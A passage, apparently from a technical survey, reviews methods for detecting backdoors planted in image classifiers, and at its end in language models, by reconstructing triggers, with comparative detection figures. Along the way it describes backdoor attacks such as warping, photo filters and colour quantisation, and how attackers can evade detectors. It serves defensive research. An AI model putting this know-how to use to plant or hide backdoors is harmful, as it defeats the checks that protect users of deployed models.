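They flag the model if $p$ is below 0.05. With ten classes, this requires $G(r_{\max})$ to be above 0.9994, so fewer than 6 in 10,000 ordinary pairs would give such an extreme value. The exponent makes the test stricter as the number of pairs grows, unlike the fixed threshold of 2. The defender can choose the false-alarm rate by setting the limit on $p$, but only if the Gamma curve fits and the pairs are independent. Pairs with the same target class may not be independent.

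For some pairs of classes, a small perturbation is enough to cause misclassification because the model already confuses them. To correct for this, Xiang and colleagues record how the share of misclassified samples rises as the perturbation grows, use that curve to estimate how large a perturbation would have caused the initial confusion, and add that amount to the measured size.

The method was tested on groups of 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers. One trigger altered four pixels, and the other was a chessboard pattern that changed each affected value by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The single-source attacks made classifiers mistake cars for trucks.

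| Models | Xiang and colleagues' basic version | Neural Cleanse, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class | 92% detected | 36% detected |
| Chessboard trigger, one source class | 92% detected | 16% detected |
| Chessboard trigger, nine source classes | 100% detected | 100% detected |
| Clean | 100% passed | 84% passed |

Xiang and colleagues judged their own method more strictly, requiring it to identify the source class as well as the target. Correcting for confused classes raised the result for four-pixel triggers to 96% and left the other results unchanged.

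The chessboard results suggest that Neural Cleanse did badly because it was looking for a change that would work on every class. It failed when the trigger was meant for one class, but caught the pattern every time when the trigger worked on all nine other classes, so the pattern's faintness was not the obstacle. The comparison leaves out Wang and colleagues' own pairwise search for backdoors meant for one class. The perfect score on clean models is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a method with a true rate of 5% would pass all 25 models 28% of the time.

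### Judging each class on its own

The pairwise test still fails with two classes, because there are only two perturbations and setting one aside leaves a single number from which to estimate a distribution. The test also assumes a single target class. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) avoids both problems by not comparing classes.

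Expected transferability (ET) measures how often a minimal change that makes the model misclassify one clean sample also makes it misclassify other samples of the same class. In a clean model, such a change usually has little effect on other samples. In a backdoored model, searching for this change can find the trigger, which works on nearly all of them. Because one sample may have several minimal changes, the detector repeats the search from random starting points, then averages the results over the samples.

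Their threshold for ET is 1/2, and a short calculation shows what this value means. Take two random samples of the same class. Let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, the transfer works in one direction only, and by symmetry each direction is equally likely. Therefore

$$\text{ET} = P_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

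So for any classifier, ET exceeds 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than mutual failure. The claim that clean models fall below 1/2 is empirical, and Xiang and colleagues prove it only for a simplified linear case. An advantage of this threshold over a limit on trigger size is that it does not depend on the size of the images.

They built two-class problems from six image datasets and used 20 clean images per class. They found every target class in 239 of 250 backdoored models, many of which had both classes as targets. On 145 clean models, they had no false alarms when searching for additive perturbations and 14 when searching for patches. They then tested nine models with more than two classes and one to three backdoors each. The highest ET in each was between 0.65 and 0.99, while three clean models scored between 0 and 0.27.

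Other detectors switch rules according to the number of classes. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes one for language models that act as classifiers. This detector calculates a $p$-value much like Xiang and colleagues' when there are enough classes, and compares the highest score with a fixed threshold when there are few.

A defender who uses a fixed threshold usually has to choose it by testing clean models, and the choice may depend on how those models were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines weights instead of searching for triggers by gradient descent. It had no false alarms until it was tested on two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which both scored about 5% above the threshold. A defender inspecting someone else's model often doesn't know what learning rate was used.

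### Natural triggers

Better statistics can't remove the main source of false alarms, which is that some clean models really do have small triggers. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give an example in *EX-RAY* from a clean ImageNet model they downloaded. A 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of the picture makes the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch contains what look like a junco's eyes and beak.

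Natural triggers are most common between similar classes. In one clean model from the second TrojAI round, two classes of artificial traffic sign were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The scanner ABS recovered a patch resembling the other sign's symbol and reported a backdoor. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round's training set had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

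A stricter size limit would not have solved the problem, because the planted patches in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When the researchers let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Ex-Ray, their method, checks whether a recovered trigger consists of the features that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. It works on the neurons of one layer inside the network. Let $g(x)$ be the activations at that layer for an input $x$, and let $h$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into a label. For a sample $x_V$ of the source class and a sample $x_T$ of the target class, the method looks for the smallest mask $M$ over the neurons such that swapping the masked activations also swaps the labels:

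$$h\big((1-M)\,g(x_V) + M\,g(x_T)\big) = T, \qquad h\big((1-M)\,g(x_T) + M\,g(x_V)\big) = V$$

Both conditions matter because a trigger can work by adding features of the target class or by suppressing features of the source class, and a test in only one direction can miss one of these.

The method computes one mask, $M_1$, between ordinary samples of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, between source samples with and without the recovered trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

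$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \,\min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big)$$

Suppose $M_1$ is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.5) for a layer with five groups of neurons. If $M_2$ is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), the overlap is 1.5, the whole of the smaller mask, so the trigger looks natural. If $M_2$ is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0.5), the overlap is 0.5 out of 2.5, and the trigger probably relies on something other than the normal difference between the classes. Because the search for masks is noisy, Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask still swaps at least 80% of the labels when used in place of the other. It judges the model clean if every recovered trigger is natural.

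Liu and colleagues added this check to ABS and tested it on patch triggers from three TrojAI rounds:

| Round | Backdoored models flagged, before and after | Clean models flagged, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 and 198 of 276 | 218 and 19 of 552 | 71.0% and 88.3% |
| 3 | 235 and 200 of 252 | 208 and 46 of 504 | 70.2% and 87.0% |
| 4 | 137 and 105 of 143 | 355 and 53 of 504 | 44.2% and 85.9% |

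Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms, but also some correct detections. In round 2, ABS alone missed 22 backdoored models, and with Ex-Ray it missed 78. The accuracy figures partly hide this loss because the test had twice as many clean models as backdoored ones. If clean and backdoored models counted equally, accuracy in round 2 would rise from 76% to 84%, a gain of 8 points instead of 17. A defender who fears a missed backdoor more than a false alarm might prefer to run ABS alone and examine the flagged models by hand.

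Yang and colleagues discourage natural triggers during the search instead of removing them afterwards. They begin with a linear classifier, where the weights for an ordinary class are a combination of that class's training samples. The target class's weights also include a contribution from the poisoned samples. If the search is restricted to directions orthogonal to a class's clean samples, an ordinary class scores zero, while the target class keeps the part of its score due to the backdoor. Deep networks don't separate the clean and backdoor contributions this neatly, so the researchers add a penalty when the internal activations of an image stamped with the trigger resemble the class's ordinary features.

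The penalty helped Neural Cleanse only modestly with clean models. With the penalty, Neural Cleanse passed them in 70% of runs on CIFAR-10 (slightly fewer than before), 74% on traffic signs and 28% on TinyImageNet. The penalty worked better with MMBD, a detector that searches for any input that makes the model favour one label by a large margin. It cut MMBD's false alarm rate on the same three datasets from 14% to 4%, 24% to 14% and 22% to 12%, respectively.

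An attacker who knows about these methods could build a trigger from the target class's own features, hoping the defender will mistake it for a natural one. Yang and colleagues tried this by blending pieces of a dog's face into other pictures, with "dog" as the target label. MMBD with the penalty still detected the backdoor in at least 90% of runs at every blending strength they tried. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on one dataset.

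### What the TrojAI organisers found

The test team that Reese and colleagues describe studied the problem in three ways. They first looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models in nine of the first twelve rounds. Round 2 had only two such models out of 72, far below the 40% that Liu and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. A natural trigger can fool one scanner without fooling most of the others, and not every team searched for triggers.

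The misjudged models tended to have had more of the adversarial training that was supposed to make planted triggers stand out. Reese and colleagues treat this only as an association. Many other clean models had similar training and were judged correctly.

The team then searched directly for natural triggers in round 11, using patches like the planted ones, which covered 5% to 15% of a traffic sign. On backdoored models, the search found the planted trigger again in some cases. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. None of this size on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. Plain black squares and random noise did worse than optimised patches, so the content of the patch mattered as well as its presence.

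Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not distort the competition's results. They base this on one round, in which every model had some adversarial training. The conclusion does not carry over to models without it, such as the clean network that classified aeroplanes as dogs when a 39-pixel patch was added.

The third study defined the problem more broadly, as any change to a feature that changes the model's answer but not the true class. Its example is a military base with a football pitch, which a model might take for a school because schools in its training data often had one. An adversary could exploit this by building a pitch. The researchers applied the definition to a satellite-image classifier and found that its error rate on military facilities differed strongly between pictures taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and those taken at other times. They did not test whether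 models with more such weaknesses cause more false alarms, and left that to later work.

### Is a natural trigger a false alarm?

Liu and colleagues say that flagging a model for natural triggers is a false alarm. They compare a backdoor scanner to a virus scanner, whose users expect few false warnings, and argue that nobody should blame a model's creators for similarities between birds. They would also treat the two cases differently, discarding or repairing a model with a planted backdoor but cautiously continuing to use one with natural triggers, because better training can't fully separate classes that look alike. If the trigger links two classes that don't look alike, the dataset may be at fault, and improving it may help.

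The opposing argument is that an attacker can use a natural trigger just as well as a planted one. If a small sticker makes a car misread a sign, the driver is in danger whether or not anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues accept that natural triggers can be exploitable and say that these triggers blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. Their test team still came to prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan", because "trojan" implies intent.

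Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. Inversion measures how easily a small change to the input forces a label. A natural trigger is therefore a correct finding if the defender reports it as a weakness, but an error if the defender reports it as a backdoor that someone planted. That error is serious when the supplier's reputation or a contract depends on the result.

A detector can also flag a model that has neither a backdoor nor a weakness. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a classifier built to report whether a picture contains a certain pattern. Adding the pattern correctly changes the label, which a detector cannot distinguish from a backdoor. The same can happen in simple tasks where the classes differ by only a few pixels. To recognise such a case, the defender has to know what the model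 is for and look at the recovered trigger.

### Using the recovered trigger

A positive verdict comes with a suspected target label and a recovered trigger that makes the model output that label. Wang and colleagues retrained their six models with the recovered triggers, which reduced the success rate of the attackers' original triggers to 6.7% or less in every model. A defender who can't retrain can use the recovered trigger to detect suspicious inputs while the model stays in service.

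Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, built such a filter. Since the recovered trigger may not look like the attacker's, the filter relies on the neurons that both triggers tend to activate. They stamp the recovered trigger onto clean images from every class except the target and record the activations in the second-to-last layer. They fit a probability distribution to these activations for each class, and another to the activations of clean images from the target class. When the deployed model assigns an image to the target class, the filter checks which distribution best fits the image's activations. If another class's distribution fits best, the filter rejects the image and suggests that it probably came from that class.

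Li and colleagues tested three triggers on CIFAR-10, planting each once for a single source class and once for all nine source classes, and used 100 clean images per class. The filter caught between 94.5% and 99.97% of the pictures carrying the attacker's trigger and rejected no clean pictures of the target class. STRIP, which does not use a recovered trigger, caught at most 16% on the same models and rejected about 5% to 6% of clean pictures, although it had done better on the networks its designers chose. The tests included only models in which the search had already found the right target label, so the figures don't account for wrong verdicts.

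## Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed pattern that covers a small part of the picture. But an attacker can choose a trigger that changes the whole picture slightly, such as a photo filter, a gentle warp or a reduction in the number of colours. Searches for patches usually miss these backdoors. Several newer methods look for the trigger in another representation of the picture, where it may be simpler.

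### What a mask and pattern can express

Stamping a patch turns a pixel value $x$ into $(1-m)x + m\Delta$, where $m$ is the mask value and $\Delta$ is the pattern's colour. The new value therefore depends only on the old value at the same position. If a pixel is 100 in two different pictures, it gets the same new value in both. And if two pictures have values $x_1$ and $x_2$ there, then

$$|x_1' - x_2'| = (1-m)\,|x_1 - x_2|$$

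so a patch either narrows the gap between two pictures or leaves it unchanged.

WaNet, an attack from 2021, warps the picture slightly, so that each pixel takes its value from a nearby point. Suppose the warp shifts one area a pixel to the left, and two pictures both have the value 100 at some position in that area. The next pixel to the right is also 100 in the first picture, which shows a plain wall, but 200 in the second, where an object begins. After the warp, the value at the original position is 100 in the first picture and 200 in the second. No mask and pattern can produce this, because they would give both pictures the same value there.

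BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels, for example from 256 to 32 with 5 bits per colour channel. Suppose those 32 levels were the multiples of 8, and two images had values of 107 and 109 at the same pixel. Those values would become 104 and 112. This would widen the gap between them from 2 to 8, which a patch can't do.

For the same reason, the formula cannot express a photo filter that raises contrast, but it can express one that lowers it. For example, $x' = 0.8x + 40$ is a mask of 0.2 and a pattern of 200 at every pixel. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that mask has a size of 10,035, about the same as a solid patch of 100 by 100 pixels. The search penalises a mask this large, and the outlier test, which flags unusually small masks, would not be expected to flag it.

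A patch search may still find such a backdoor, because the backdoor may also respond to some small patch that the attacker never intended, as happened in the Trojan Square model. But when the formula can't express the trigger, the defender can't count on such a patch existing.

### Patch searches on filters and warps

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters. For each of five kinds of trigger, they ran several scanners on 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

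| Scanner | Patch, all classes | Patch, one class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, set up for filters | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE's scanners | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

In the third row, ABS looks for a linear change to the colours instead of a patch. This describes the Nashville filter well, since that filter just changes the values in a colour channel, but it doesn't describe the Toaster filter. As a result, this version of ABS still missed many models with filter triggers, even though it was built for filters. It also did worse on patches than ordinary ABS.

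Cheng and colleagues examined one ImageNet model with a warping backdoor. Neural Cleanse found a trigger for the target label, but it was so large that it was no different from an ordinary object of the target class. If a large enough cat is pasted onto any picture, the model will probably classify the picture as a cat. The target label did not stand out from the others, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the model. The filter version of ABS found a change that worked only 20% of the time.

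Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the gradients. The inputs that activate such a backdoor may form a small, isolated region, while ordinary pictures of the target class form a much larger one. A search that starts from a clean picture follows the gradient towards the larger region. This explanation is plausible, but they support it with a sketch of the loss rather than a measurement.

### Two kinds of generality

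Trigger inversion works the same way whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or a tampered model, because it doesn't use information about how the backdoor was inserted. But it doesn't automatically cover every kind of trigger. Each search needs a formula for how a trigger changes a picture, and it can find only triggers that the formula can produce.

A defender can run a separate scanner for each known kind of trigger and flag the model if any scanner finds one. Cheng and colleagues point out that this suited the TrojAI competition, where the organisers announced the type of trigger, its range of sizes and its possible locations before each round. Defenders outside a competition don't have this information. In *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) add that there are infinitely many ways to work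 a trigger into a digital image, so no collection of specialised scanners can cover them all. Each extra scanner also increases the chance of a false alarm.

BEAGLE tries to learn the formula from attacks already caught. It starts with a backdoored model and ten pictures that carry the trigger, and splits each picture into a clean version and a trigger. It uses a pretrained image generator to make the clean versions look realistic, and checks that the recovered trigger also works on other clean pictures. The trigger is either a mask and pattern, or a transformation in which each new pixel is a weighted sum of the 3-by-3 block around the old one, plus a constant. The transformation can approximate a small warp because a pixel can take its value from a neighbour.

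BEAGLE then summarises the triggers from several attacks, for example by their typical sizes and positions, and adds a term to the scanner's loss that steers the search towards similar triggers. The scanners in the table were built using three backdoored models per attack and then run on different models. Someone has to catch an attack before BEAGLE can use it, so BEAGLE can't help detect the first model that an attacker backdoors by a new method.

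### Searching for the space as well as the trigger

UNICORN does without captured samples. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a trigger which looks complicated in pixels may be a fixed mask and pattern in some other representation of the picture, its trigger space. They define a picture with a trigger as

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ converts the picture to the other representation, $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back, and $m$ and $t$ are the mask and pattern in between. If $\phi$ leaves the picture as it is, this is the patch formula again.

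A picture with only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, shows what $\phi$ adds. Suppose $\phi$ replaces them with their average $(a+b)/2$ and half their difference $(a-b)/2$, and the trigger leaves the average alone but sets the second number to 5. The picture (100, 60) has an average of 80 and becomes (85, 75), while (100, 20) has an average of 60 and becomes (65, 55). No patch could have done this, because the first pixel was 100 in both pictures but became 85 in one and 65 in the other. In the new representation, however, the trigger just sets one number to a fixed value.

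Wang and colleagues sort known triggers into four spaces. Patches, blended images and faint wave patterns belong to pixel space, photo filters to what they call signal space, warping to feature space, and colour quantisation to numerical space. The defender doesn't know which space the attacker used, so UNICORN learns $\phi$ along with the trigger. It uses two neural networks, $P$ for $\phi$ and $Q$ for $\phi^{-1}$. Both are U-Nets, a common design for turning one image into another. For each label $y_t$, gradient descent adjusts the weights of both networks, the mask and the pattern to minimise

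$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'), y_t\big), \qquad x' = Q\big((1-m)\cdot P(x) + m\cdot t\big)$$

subject to four constraints:

| Constraint | Default limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Invertibility | $\lVert Q(P(x)) - x\rVert < 0.01$ | The networks altering the picture by themselves, without the trigger |
| Mask size | At most 10% of the space | A trigger that replaces the whole picture |
| Visual similarity | SSIM above 0.85 | A trigger that makes the picture unrecognisable |
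| Separation of activations | Loss below 0.5 | A change that has nothing to do with the backdoor |

SSIM is a standard measure of how alike two images look, and identical images score 1. When Wang and colleagues removed the similarity constraint, the main content of the altered pictures became hard to make out. Each constraint is a penalty that applies only when the search violates the constraint's limit.

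### Why a freer search needs a stricter test

$P$ and $Q$ can use the whole image and change each image differently. This makes them flexible enough to produce something like adversarial examples, which also work on clean models. A search with this much freedom could therefore make almost any model output almost any label, so its success would be weak evidence of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also warn that an unconstrained search yields general transformations that are not specific to the injected backdoor.

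The separation constraint deals with this by looking inside the model. Split the network at its last convolutional layer. Let $h(x)$ be the activations there and $g$ the rest of the network, which turns activations into a label. A second mask, $m'$, selects about 10% of the activations. The search then takes those activations from a picture with the candidate trigger and all the others from a different, clean picture $x''$:

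$$\mathcal{L}\Big(g\big(m'\cdot h(x') + (1-m')\cdot h(x'')\big),\; y_t\Big) < 0.5$$

A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the target label a probability of 61%. In a backdoored model, the activations that respond to the trigger should determine the label regardless of what else is in the picture, so they should still produce the target label after this transplant. An adversarial change that works by slightly altering one picture's own features is less likely to do so. Wang and colleagues write the condition as if the two sets of activations were perpendicular, but the loss measures whether the transplant works.

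They tested the idea on a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor. After they replaced the remaining activations with those from 100 random clean pictures, the backdoor still worked 95.32% of the time.

The constraint also made a large difference to UNICORN itself. Averaged over eight attacks on one network design, the recovered triggers worked on 94.25% of test pictures with the constraint and 64.56% without it. An extra constraint can only make the loss harder to minimise during the search, but the test pictures were not the ones used in the search. Without the constraint, the two networks had probably learned changes that suited the few samples they were given and did not carry over to others.

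Adding the same constraint to Neural Cleanse barely helped, because the constraint improves the test of candidate triggers but the search still can't produce the right candidate. On models with a filter called 1977 as the trigger, the success rate of the triggers Neural Cleanse recovered rose from 63.63% to 70.35%, and its detection accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55%.

Meeting the constraint doesn't prove that a backdoor exists. In a clean model, a small set of activations that strongly indicate "dog" might also survive a transplant into a picture of an aeroplane.

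### Recovered triggers and detected models

Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN on eight attacks and nine network designs, using CIFAR-10 and 200 classes from ImageNet, with ten clean samples per class. The recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60%. The rate varied little between spaces, and was lowest for colour quantisation, at 93.92%.

This figure measures how well a recovered trigger works on a model known to have a backdoor. It isn't detection accuracy, because it leaves out clean models, where the same search might also succeed. The detection results, in an appendix, come from a smaller test with 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each of three attacks. UNICORN flags a model if the recovered trigger for any label works on more than 90% of pictures. It uses success rate instead of trigger size because the constraints already limit the size.

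| Trigger | Success rate of recovered trigger: Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | Detection accuracy: Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 96.54% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Warping | 61.90% | 99.95% | 67.5% | 92.5% |
| Colour quantisation | 55.83% | 99.33% | Not tested | Not tested |

On patches, UNICORN's triggers worked better than Neural Cleanse's, but it detected no more models, and K-Arm classified all 40 correctly. UNICORN's advantage in detection was entirely in the other spaces. Neural Cleanse missed 18 of the 20 models with a filter backdoor, and UNICORN missed none. Among the models with a warping backdoor, Neural Cleanse missed 12 and UNICORN missed two.

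UNICORN wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models. That is a small sample for judging false alarms, since a method with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would flag at most one of 20 clean models about 18% of the time.

The limits on the constraints also reflect a guess about the attacker. To test the effect of the limit on mask size, Wang and colleagues compared the activations caused by the recovered trigger with those caused by the real one. For a patch, the similarity was 0.88 when the mask was limited to 10% of the space, but 0.46 when it was limited to 1%. So UNICORN still assumes a fairly small trigger, although the trigger no longer has to be small in pixels.

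UNICORN's search took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on the same CIFAR-10 network. Li and colleagues object that the search would take much longer for a backdoor that affects only one class, because it might need a separate pair of U-Nets for each of the 90 ordered pairs of ten classes. They also say the defender needs either ready-made U-Nets or substantial computation to train them on clean data before the search. This second objection seems mistaken, because UNICORN trains the U-Nets during the search, on the same ten samples per class.

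The method can also handle encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) rather than a label. For these, Wang and colleagues searched for a trigger that moved every picture's embedding close to that of one reference picture, such as an aeroplane. When they built classifiers on a backdoored encoder, the recovered triggers worked 97.01% of the time on average, compared with 97.87% for the originals. *InverTune* (2025) also searches in embedding space, for triggers in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It still uses a mask and pattern, but reports that they can reconstruct scattered triggers and changes to the whole image. A mask can approximate many such changes if the search doesn't require it to be small.

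### Looking for the trigger inside the network

Three other methods use the network's activations instead of searching for a space in which the trigger is simple. Each relies on a different assumption about those activations.

FeatureRE came a year before UNICORN, from largely the same group. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, noticed that pictures with a trigger tended to produce nearly the same values in the few neurons most responsible for the backdoor, while clean pictures did not. They saw this in networks with six different backdoors, including a filter and a warp. If three neurons had the activations $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ and the backdoor used only the third, every picture with the trigger might have $a_3 \approx 7$, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ free to vary. Those points form a flat plane, so the assumption is that the trigger sends every picture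 to a hyperplane,

$$H = \{a : m\cdot a = m\cdot t\}$$

where $m$ and $t$ are now a mask and pattern over the activations. FeatureRE trains a U-Net, $F$, to alter pictures, and sets $t$ to the average of the masked activations that the altered pictures produce. It searches for the $F$ and $m$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g((1-m)\cdot h(x) + m\cdot t),\; y_t\big)$$

while keeping the altered pictures close to the originals, the mask below 5% of the activations, and the masked activations nearly equal from one altered picture to the next. It flags a model if planting $t$ in the activations of clean pictures produces the target label more than 80% of the time. The altered pictures themselves don't count towards that score. They only ensure that some real change to the input could produce these activations.

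In tests on three datasets, this gave an average detection accuracy of 93%. On the input-aware attack, in which a network generates a different trigger for each picture, it reached 95%, compared with 55% for K-Arm. An attacker who knows about the hyperplane can try to avoid it. When Wang and colleagues trained backdoored models to mix the two sets of activations, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%, but the models' accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 94.34% to 87.36%.

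CEPA, the method of Li and colleagues, assumes that the trigger shifts the activations of every picture by about the same amount. The change to the pixels may differ from picture to picture, as it does with a warp. CEPA therefore gives each clean sample its own small change $\delta_x$ and looks for a shared shift $\mu$ in the activations:

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(-\log p_t(x+\delta_x) + \lambda\,\big\lVert h(x+\delta_x) - h(x) - \mu\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

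The first term is low when $p_t$, the probability the model gives the target label for the changed picture, is high. The second is low when all the shifts are similar. The search alternates between adjusting the $\delta_x$ by gradient descent and setting $\mu$ to the average shift. For a clean label, the $\delta_x$ should be ordinary adversarial changes, and there is no reason to expect these to be similar. For the backdoor's target label, $\mu$ should be large and the spread around it small, so CEPA looks for outliers in the size of $\mu$ and in the ratio of the spread to that size.

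The evidence for CEPA is thin. Li and colleagues report anomaly indices on two measures for four backdoored CIFAR-10 models and one clean one. At the fifth layer, both indices exceeded 2 for all four backdoored models, and neither exceeded 0.5 for the clean model. At the thirteenth layer, both measures missed a faint chessboard pattern, and the clean model had an index of 2.02 on one of them. The rule Li and colleagues suggest, which is to check several layers and flag a model if any index reaches 2, would therefore have flagged the clean model. The method took about two hours on a CIFAR-10 network that takes 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours on a network with 100 classes, although Li and colleagues describe it as scalable.

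Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from the opposite side. They argue that a defender has clean samples but no example of the backdoor, so it is easier to identify the clean activations first. Their method, BTI-DBF, looks for a mask that solves

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(m\cdot h(x)), y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g((1-m)\cdot h(x)), y\big)\Big]$$

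so that the model answers correctly with the selected activations and incorrectly with the rest. It then trains a generator to change each picture in a way that preserves the selected activations and alters the others as much as possible, with a limit on how far the picture itself can move. The label that the model most often gives the results is the suspected target.

This procedure doesn't need a formula for the trigger or a separate search for each label. On CIFAR-10 it took 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time. However, it assumes that the backdoor uses activations the model doesn't need for clean pictures. Without the first step, BTI-DBF found the right label for only 24% of warping backdoors, instead of 100%.

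### Results from other researchers

Xu and colleagues compared the methods by training ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack, running each method five times on each model, and counting how often the method identified the correct target label. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
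| Blended image | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Warping | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Colour quantisation | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

UNICORN's result on quantisation shows why a trigger's success rate is not enough. In the UNICORN paper, the triggers recovered for this attack worked 99.33% of the time, but here the method usually pointed to the wrong label. FeatureRE did far worse on warping than the 93% its paper reports on the same dataset, although that figure measures how often it flagged the right models, not how often it named the right label.

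These tests included no clean models. Yang and colleagues supplied some in late 2025, and also made the backdoors harder to find by using the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. On CIFAR-10, with triggers meant for every class, they found:

| Method | Clean models passed | Patch | Warping | Input-aware | Colour quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 52% | 54% | 56% | 34% | 40% |
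| BTI-DBF | 0% | 72% | 34% | 32% | 6% |
| MMBD | 86% | 82% | 90% | 76% | 0% |
| MMBD with Yang and colleagues' penalty | 96% | 92% | 88% | 84% | 36% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the missed backdoors to their low poisoning rates, such as 0.1% for the patch attack, compared with 5% in the test by UNICORN's designers. But poisoning rates can't explain the false alarms on clean models, which weren't poisoned. UNICORN passed 19 of 20 clean models in its designers' test but only about half of the runs here, although both tests used the same dataset and the same number of clean samples. The gap is too wide to be due to chance in a small test, and it suggests that the separation constraint doesn't reliably stop the U-Nets from forcing labels in clean models.

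BTI-DBF scored zero for a different reason. It always names some label, because changing the leftover activations will push any model towards one answer or another. Xu and colleagues designed it to repair models that the defender already distrusts. In that role it cut the attack success rate below 10% in all 16 of their tests and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than 5 points. Yang and colleagues had to add a decision rule to use it as a detector, and even a strict version passed only 40% of clean CIFAR-10 models.

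Detectors that don't assume a formula for the trigger can also miss an entire type of backdoor. MMBD, which looks for an unusually large margin instead of a trigger, reached 90% on warping backdoors but missed every quantisation backdoor.

Two detectors from May 2026 drop the search as well. One, by Yu and colleagues, reads the weights of the last layer. They compared it with FeatureRE on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models covering four datasets, with triggers that included patches, warps and colour quantisation. FeatureRE caught 43.67% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 12.86% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse, which is not designed for triggers other than patches, caught 53% to 70% on the three datasets of colour images. The last-layer scanner caught about 97% on this set and on a larger one with 4,320 backdoored models, but its false alarm rate rose to 4.19% on the larger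 set.

In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a method called HTell, which feeds random numbers into the final part of the network in place of activations from a picture. They argue that a backdoor enlarges the region of activations that leads to the target label, so random activations land there too often. HTell caught 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models, falsely flagged 2.11% of clean ones, and took about 13 milliseconds per model.

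Both detectors look for an effect common to many kinds of trigger, so a defender can use them without knowing what the trigger looks like. But the last-layer scanner still depends partly on known attacks, because its designers chose its settings using 864 backdoored models made with the same kinds of attack on the same datasets. A defender facing an unfamiliar trigger or a new type of model would have no such collection. Neither detector produces a trigger that the defender can examine.

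How much that matters depends on what the defender wants to do next. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that earlier work focused more on identifying the target label than on reconstructing the trigger precisely, partly because a poor reconstruction can still be good enough for repair. Once the defender knows the label, retraining with random images in place of the trigger can bring the attack success rate below 30%. But some newer attacks hide the trigger among features of the source class, and an imprecise search may return those features instead. *Isolate Trigger* also found that triggers covering the full image are significantly harder to detect and repair.

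## Searching for triggers in text and language models

A defender can search for an image trigger in small steps, by making pixels slightly brighter or darker, but text can't be changed gradually. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The rest of the network is differentiable, but the table has no entries between one token and the next, so the gradient stops at the lookup. A defender could use gradient descent to change the embeddings directly, but the result would usually match no token in the table, so an attacker could not type it.

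Trying every phrase isn't practical either. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers, according to *CSO-LLM*.

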